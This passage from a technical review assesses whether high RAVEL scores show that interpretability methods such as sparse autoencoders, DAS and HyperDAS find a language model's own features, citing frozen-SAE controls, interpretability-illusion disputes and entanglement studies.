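The paper's headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, is between the soft-frozen decoder and full training in layer 12 of Gemma, where the two fully frozen designs score clearly lower. In the other two columns every SAE scores near 0.5, the same as doing nothing, so those columns give little evidence about whether learned directions matter. The model may already have moved the facts away from the city's token by those layers, which is how Chaudhary and Geiger explained the fall in their DAS scores after layer 7 of GPT-2 small.

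The headline result is damaging to the extent that a soft-frozen decoder is random. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that, in 2,304 dimensions, the chance that any of the 73,728 features could turn far enough to match a given direction exactly is below 10⁻³¹⁵. They conclude that the SAE must get its score by combining nearly random directions.

But a soft-frozen feature can still move a long way toward a real direction in the model, although it always keeps a large random component. If it turns 37 degrees toward a target perpendicular to its starting point, its cosine similarity to that target reaches 0.6, whereas two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, the score fell to 0.68. With no turning, it was 0.56. The RAVEL score therefore does respond to learned directions,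 but most of the gain comes from the first 18 degrees.

The frozen encoder's score of 0.64 is in some ways more surprising, because what activates each of its features is largely arbitrary. How the features are selected may explain part of this score. A mask trained on the model's answers can select from tens of thousands of features, and a large enough collection will contain some useful combinations even if few features are meaningful on their own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest a related explanation for the decoder results, that the encoder learns to select from many random directions, but they say they haven't confirmed the mechanism.

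In a separate experiment with artificial data, they showed more directly that an SAE can rebuild its input fairly well from the wrong parts. They built vectors from 3,200 known directions, some used far more often than others, and trained four kinds of SAE to recover them. All four explained about 71% of the variance in the vectors, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%.

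A good RAVEL score is thus weak evidence that an SAE's individual features match the concepts a model uses. The result doesn't show that the features don't match them, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

### A repeatable score can still mislead

Chanin checked whether each test in the same suite gives stable results and can distinguish better SAEs from worse ones. Chanin ran each test five times, with different random seeds, on the Gemma Scope SAE that scored 0.71. RAVEL's Disentangle score had a standard deviation of 0.001, or 0.2% of its mean, which made it one of the most repeatable scores in the suite. Chanin estimates that a difference of 0.004 between two SAEs' scores is too large to be noise from the test itself.

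The two components of the score vary far more between runs than the score itself. Cause averaged 0.676 with a standard deviation of 0.019, and Iso averaged 0.736 with a standard deviation of 0.018. If they varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, more than ten times the observed figure. Runs with higher Cause must therefore have lower Iso, so that the differences almost cancel. Each run's mask probably settles at a different point in the trade-off between moving enough of the target attribute and leaving the others alone. A single run therefore gives a reliable overall score but not reliable values for Cause and Iso.

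The Disentangle score can also detect differences between similar SAEs, within limits. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design, three times each, and scored them at intervals during training. The choice of variant explained 25% of the variation in the Disentangle score. It explained more than 20% for only seven of the study's 34 scores, a level that pure noise would reach less than once in a thousand trials. But differences between training runs of the same variant explained another 26% of the variation in the Disentangle score, and the best variant was not the same in all three sets of runs.

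The scores behind the frozen-SAE result, 0.728 and 0.720, also differ by less than the variation between training runs. Korznikov and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.05 across three seeds, so the difference doesn't show which way of training is better, even though it is twice Chanin's threshold for comparing two individual SAEs.

A test can be stable and sensitive without measuring the right thing. Chanin points out that an arbitrary function of an SAE's features could pass both checks if it was repeatable. To check validity, Chanin trained SAEs on artificial vectors whose true features were known, then compared test scores with how well the SAEs had recovered those features. This exposed a serious fault in Spurious Correlation Removal, another test in the suite, which ranked a perfect SAE below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL this way because it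 requires a real language model that answers questions, and nobody has a list of such a model's true features.

The two papers are therefore compatible. RAVEL gives very consistent measurements of how well a trained mask can use an SAE's features to change one fact and preserve others. An SAE with partly random directions can work well for this, and it will then get the same high score each time it is tested.

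When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a trained SAE, so that each feature wrote another feature's direction, its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29. An SAE with entirely random weights also scored 0.29. Both scores are well below the score for making no intervention, presumably because the reconstruction destroyed the model's information about the entity. The frozen SAEs avoid this because training fits the free half of the network to the restricted half. A high score rules out an SAE whose encoder and decoder don't work together, but it doesn't establish that the model itself uses the features.

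Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and reporting the gap between them. In layer 12 of Gemma, full training beats a frozen decoder by about 0.16 and a frozen encoder by about 0.08, but has no measurable advantage over a soft-frozen decoder. Neither study that compared SAEs with neurons included these controls, so it is unknown how much their SAEs' scores depended on the learned directions.

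## Whether a high score reveals the model's own structure

SAEs with partly random directions can match fully trained ones on RAVEL, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a method has found features the model uses. Supervised methods score higher still, but they raise a similar doubt. They learn from the results of swaps, so they may create the effect they are searching for. The inference from a high score to an understanding of the model runs as follows:

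1. Swapping the feature changes the attribute and leaves the others alone.
2. The swap works through a pathway that the model itself uses when it answers normally.
3. The feature is therefore how the model represents the attribute.

A high RAVEL score shows that intervening on a feature can change one attribute of an entity, such as the country a city is in, while largely preserving its other attributes. To conclude that the feature is part of the model's own structure, we also need evidence that the model uses it when no one intervenes, which no RAVEL score measures directly. Even with that evidence, the feature may be only one of several places where the model keeps the attribute.

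### A search powerful enough to cheat

In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues use a second neural network to choose the tokens and the subspace for each intervention. With MDAS, the experimenter chooses which token to swap, and training produces one fixed subspace per attribute. The HyperDAS network takes as input a short description of the attribute, such as "the country of a city", and Llama 3 8B's internal states on both prompts. It pairs a token in the source prompt with one in the base prompt, then reflects a learned subspace to produce a 128-dimensional subspace for that case. The researchers then run an ordinary interchange intervention at the chosen tokens.

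The table gives scores in percent, with Cause before Iso for each entity type. The symmetric version must choose tokens the same way for the base and source prompts.

| Method | Cities | Verbs | Disentangle, all five types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 55.8 / 77.9 | 74.3 / 79.6 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, trained per entity type | 70.8 / 93.9 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, trained on all types at once | 58.8 / 90.5 | 86.9 / 95.8 | 80.7 |
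| Symmetric, trained per entity type | 76.9 / 90.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 | 76.9 |
| Symmetric, trained on all types at once | 16.8 / 94.7 | 13.6 / 97.8 | 54.8 |

Access to the base prompt gave the network a shortcut. Suppose the description specifies latitude, but the base prompt ends "is a city in the country of". The network can detect the mismatch and swap nothing, which leaves the right answer in place. When the two match, it can swap anything that changes the output. A network that did this perfectly would score 100% on both Cause and Iso without separating any attributes. Sun and colleagues found that HyperDAS learned this shortcut. They blocked it by hiding the part of the base prompt that begins where the attribute is named.

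They also had to limit how the network combined tokens, because it can blend several during training but must pair them one to one at test time. They added a penalty for spreading a swap across many tokens. Without the penalty, the network copied the last token of the source entity's name into most of the base prompt. With too heavy a penalty, it blended many of the source's states into a new vector, which is closer to steering the model than to interpreting it. On occupations, versions with no penalty, a moderate one and an excessive one all scored about 94% while blending was allowed, so they could not be distinguished by score alone. The two extreme versions failed once the test required one-to-one pairs.

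The symmetric version tests whether an attribute can be read and written in the same place, as one would expect if it has a location. For cities with three-token names, the unconstrained network read from the last token in at least 95% of source prompts but most often wrote to the second-to-last. The symmetric network used the last token for both. Its overall score of 76.9 is barely above that of MDAS, but most of the drop from the unconstrained network's 84.7 comes from verbs. On cities it averages about 84, slightly more than the unconstrained network and 17 points more than MDAS. Reading and writing in different places therefore doesn't explain HyperDAS's advantage over MDAS on cities.

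When the symmetric network was trained on all five entity types at once, its Cause scores fell to between 2.0 and 21.6. Its total score was 54.8, close to the 50 it would get by doing nothing. The same constraint worked well for cities alone, so the low scores may come from a failure of training and reveal little about Llama 3.

HyperDAS also had an easier test than RAVEL's Entity split. Its training data covered all 3,552 cities, and the test used new prompts about those same cities. Its score of 84.7 is evidence that the method handles new wording, but not that it works on new entities.

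### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

A search can also mislead when its only freedom is the choice of a direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that takes a number x and computes three hidden values:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

Only h₃ carries the signal to the output. h₁ has no effect on the output, and h₂ could change it but is always zero. With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ would have given the same output, but swapping h₁ or h₂ alone would have left the output unchanged. The combined swap changes the output because it uses the values of h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

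Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on a task where the model has to complete sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for this position signal in the residual stream at layer 8 and another in that layer's MLP, a block that processes each token separately. The earlier work had found that this MLP contributes little to the task.

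The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average. The share of answers that changed is in parentheses.

| What they swapped | Inside the MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% (4.2%) | 140.7% (74.8%) |
| Only the part that the relevant later components read | 13.5% (0.2%) | 127.5% (63.1%) |
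| The whole vector | −8% (0.0%) | 123.6% (54.8%) |

When the part of the direction that later components ignore is removed, the effect survives in the residual stream but mostly disappears in the MLP. There was an effective direction even after the MLP's weights were replaced with random numbers, which suggests that the direction depends little on what the MLP learned. In GPT-2 XL, some MLP directions made the model give one landmark's location for another, and these also depended on a part that the model ignores.

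Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include four of RAVEL's five authors, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later computation ignores, so a genuine feature will usually include some of that variation. In their calculation, even h₃ in the toy network fails the test, because the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5 when they keep only the part of h₃ that affects the output.

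However, that calculation uses a shortened vector. If the remaining part is rescaled to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 again and h₃ passes. The misleading direction also passes, because this network's output depends on only one direction in its hidden layer. The toy example therefore can't show whether the test separates real features from false ones.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. They treat a 4% rate of changed answers as a failure to find anything, because the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift still matters, because three such components together could change the answer. In the landmark experiment, DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on that same pair, so the direction only had to produce the source's answer for that pair.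 Wu and colleagues say that DAS needs many training examples and separate test examples.

Despite their dispute, the two groups agree on some points. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found about 4% in the MLP, and 70% in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where RAVEL runs it.

RAVEL benefits only partly from this. The name experiment swapped the final token of the prompt, from which the model makes its prediction. RAVEL swaps the last token of the entity's name, and later tokens may already have received information from that token in earlier layers. A swap at layer 16 can therefore leave part of the model's normal pathway unchanged.

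### Featurizers flexible enough to fit anything

DAS can choose only a linear subspace. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) drop that limit in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They prove that if a network solves a task, then for any algorithm (a set of variables and rules) that solves the same task, some invertible featurizer makes swaps in the network match swaps in the algorithm perfectly. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different internal vectors, and that every layer has some vector leading to each possible output.

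Roughly, such a featurizer can recover the input from the vector and compute whatever variables the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can output a vector that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The featurizer then performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such featurizers on the name task in Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Flexible nonlinear featurizers matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear featurizers came close only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own. But in a small network that compared pairs of inputs, the flexible featurizers stayed near 50% accuracy for an algorithm that copies the first input. The researchers attribute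 this to the featurizer's limited size.

These results favor the linear subspaces that DAS and MDAS use. They apply less clearly to HyperDAS. Each of its swaps is linear, but it chooses the tokens and the subspace after reading both prompts, so it has more freedom than a method with a single fixed subspace.

The linear limit also needs its own justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical treatment of the same theorem, argues that this justification can't come from an account of explanation based purely on manipulation and control. A RAVEL score measures only manipulation and control, so it can't provide the justification.

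Linearity does not remove the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) considers a language model with an extra neuron that has no causal role. A direction at 45 degrees to both that neuron and the one that controls grammatical number can make a subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural, although the model has no such link. The construction works like the toy network's combination of h₁ and h₂.

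RAVEL's design rules out some false results. A method that had merely memorized answers for its training cities would fail on new ones, and a method whose swap always made the model output the source's answer, or replaced the whole entity, would fail the Iso test. To pass both tests, a linear subspace must draw on real information about cities outside its training set and affect only one kind of answer.

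But a dormant pathway could meet those conditions too. The vector for "Paris" might contain some information about the continent that the model never uses at that layer, and the search might connect that information to a direction that changes continent answers. This would be hard to detect without a known list of the model's true features.

### Facts that a model should keep together

A low Iso score is also ambiguous, because the method may have failed to find the right feature or the model may not store the two attributes separately. Huang and colleagues consider evidence that two attributes can't be separated an insight into how the model organizes its knowledge. They describe the remaining side effects between the most entangled pairs, such as country and language, as seemingly unavoidable.

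The opposing worry is that RAVEL penalizes a model for being consistent. If an intervention changes the model's country for Paris to Japan, the continent should arguably change to Asia too, but RAVEL counts "Asia" as an error. Suppose a model derives the continent from the country, so that changing the country always changes the continent and nothing else. Ignoring swaps between cities on the same continent, a perfect "country" feature would score 0.9 with RAVEL's six city attributes and 0.75 with the three in SAEBench. In the GPT-2 test, which used only country and continent, it would score 0.5, the same as doing nothing.

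Some other benchmarks require such side effects. Huang and colleagues mention MQuAKE and RippleEdits, which test whether editing one fact in a model also changes the facts that follow from it. An edit that moved Paris to Japan but left it in Europe would be incomplete by that standard, while RAVEL gives those answers full marks.

The two views are compatible if RAVEL only tests whether separate features exist, without implying that a good model should have them. But using the score to rank methods is a problem, because a method that accurately captured a link between country and continent would rank below one that found a way to change the country alone. MDAS did find a "country" subspace in Llama 2 that can be changed with little effect on the continent. Llama 2 may store the continent separately, or the training objective may have led MDAS to a combination of values that the model never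 reaches by itself, and the score would be the same in either case.

Researchers also decide how strongly to favor separating attributes. The RAVEL score gives Cause and Iso equal weight. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, the training data for the language attribute had five pairs testing language for every pair testing another attribute. Muratore and Mathis point to the more basic choice of how to determine what a swap should change. They measured this from the model itself in every task except RAVEL, where they took the rule from the benchmark.

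### Features that look separate but act together

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether features that appear to represent one concept also control only that concept. They generated about 382,000 training sentences from a grammar and labeled each for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which let them control how often two concepts occurred together. They trained several kinds of SAE on the internal states of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

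The SAE features looked well separated when judged by correlation. Most predicted only one concept, although each concept was generally spread over about ten features. The researchers then took the feature most correlated with each concept and set it to five times its maximum value in the training data. They added the reconstruction error back so that only the steering could change the model's behavior. They used classifiers on the final layer to measure how much every concept changed.

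Steering usually moved the intended concept, but it moved others too. The researchers calculated a score by dividing the effect on the target by the total effect on all values of the other concepts. The average score ranged from 0.25 to 0.84, depending on the SAE and the model. At 0.25, the side effects add up to four times the intended effect, although they are spread over seven to nine other values. A few features scored above 1.

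The effect of steering two features at once was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of 0.98 or higher (1 would be a perfect match). Each feature therefore seems to act independently of the others, and interference between them doesn't explain why a single feature affects several concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues conclude that showing two features occupy separate spaces doesn't establish that either one controls a single concept. Researchers have to change a feature and observe the output to test that.

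This supports testing side effects by intervention, as RAVEL does. It is weaker evidence about RAVEL features, because the study steered one SAE feature at a time and pushed it well beyond its normal range. Steering that strongly may have caused some of the side effects. RAVEL instead copies values that the model reaches on another prompt, and it can swap many features together.

The result also shows a limit of the Iso score, which tests a "country" feature against only five other attributes of a city. The same feature might also change the model's answers about the city's population, climate or reputation, but RAVEL has no prompts that test for this.

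### Which attributes, prompts and models

People chose RAVEL's attributes in advance, partly because the attributes have clear answers. *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, which proposes a way to find concepts without labels, argues that relying on labels biases methods toward predefined features that are easy to annotate. A model may organize its knowledge of cities by properties that have no convenient name, such as how often two places appear in the same texts. RAVEL can show that a subspace for "country" exists, but not that "country" is one of the model's own basic units.

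The prompts are also narrow. Most require a single fact that the model already knows, usually a word or a number. They don't test whether the same feature controls the country attribute when the model plans a trip, translates a document or reasons through several steps. Mueller, Lee and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their study, which used four categorical concepts and sentences from one grammar.

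The main RAVEL results all come from models with about 8 billion parameters or fewer, and *Bucketing the Good Apples* still used one of about that size in May 2026. Each test needs access to a model's internal states, which outside researchers have only for models with public weights. Larger models might separate attributes more cleanly, or they might link related facts more tightly because they reason about them more consistently.
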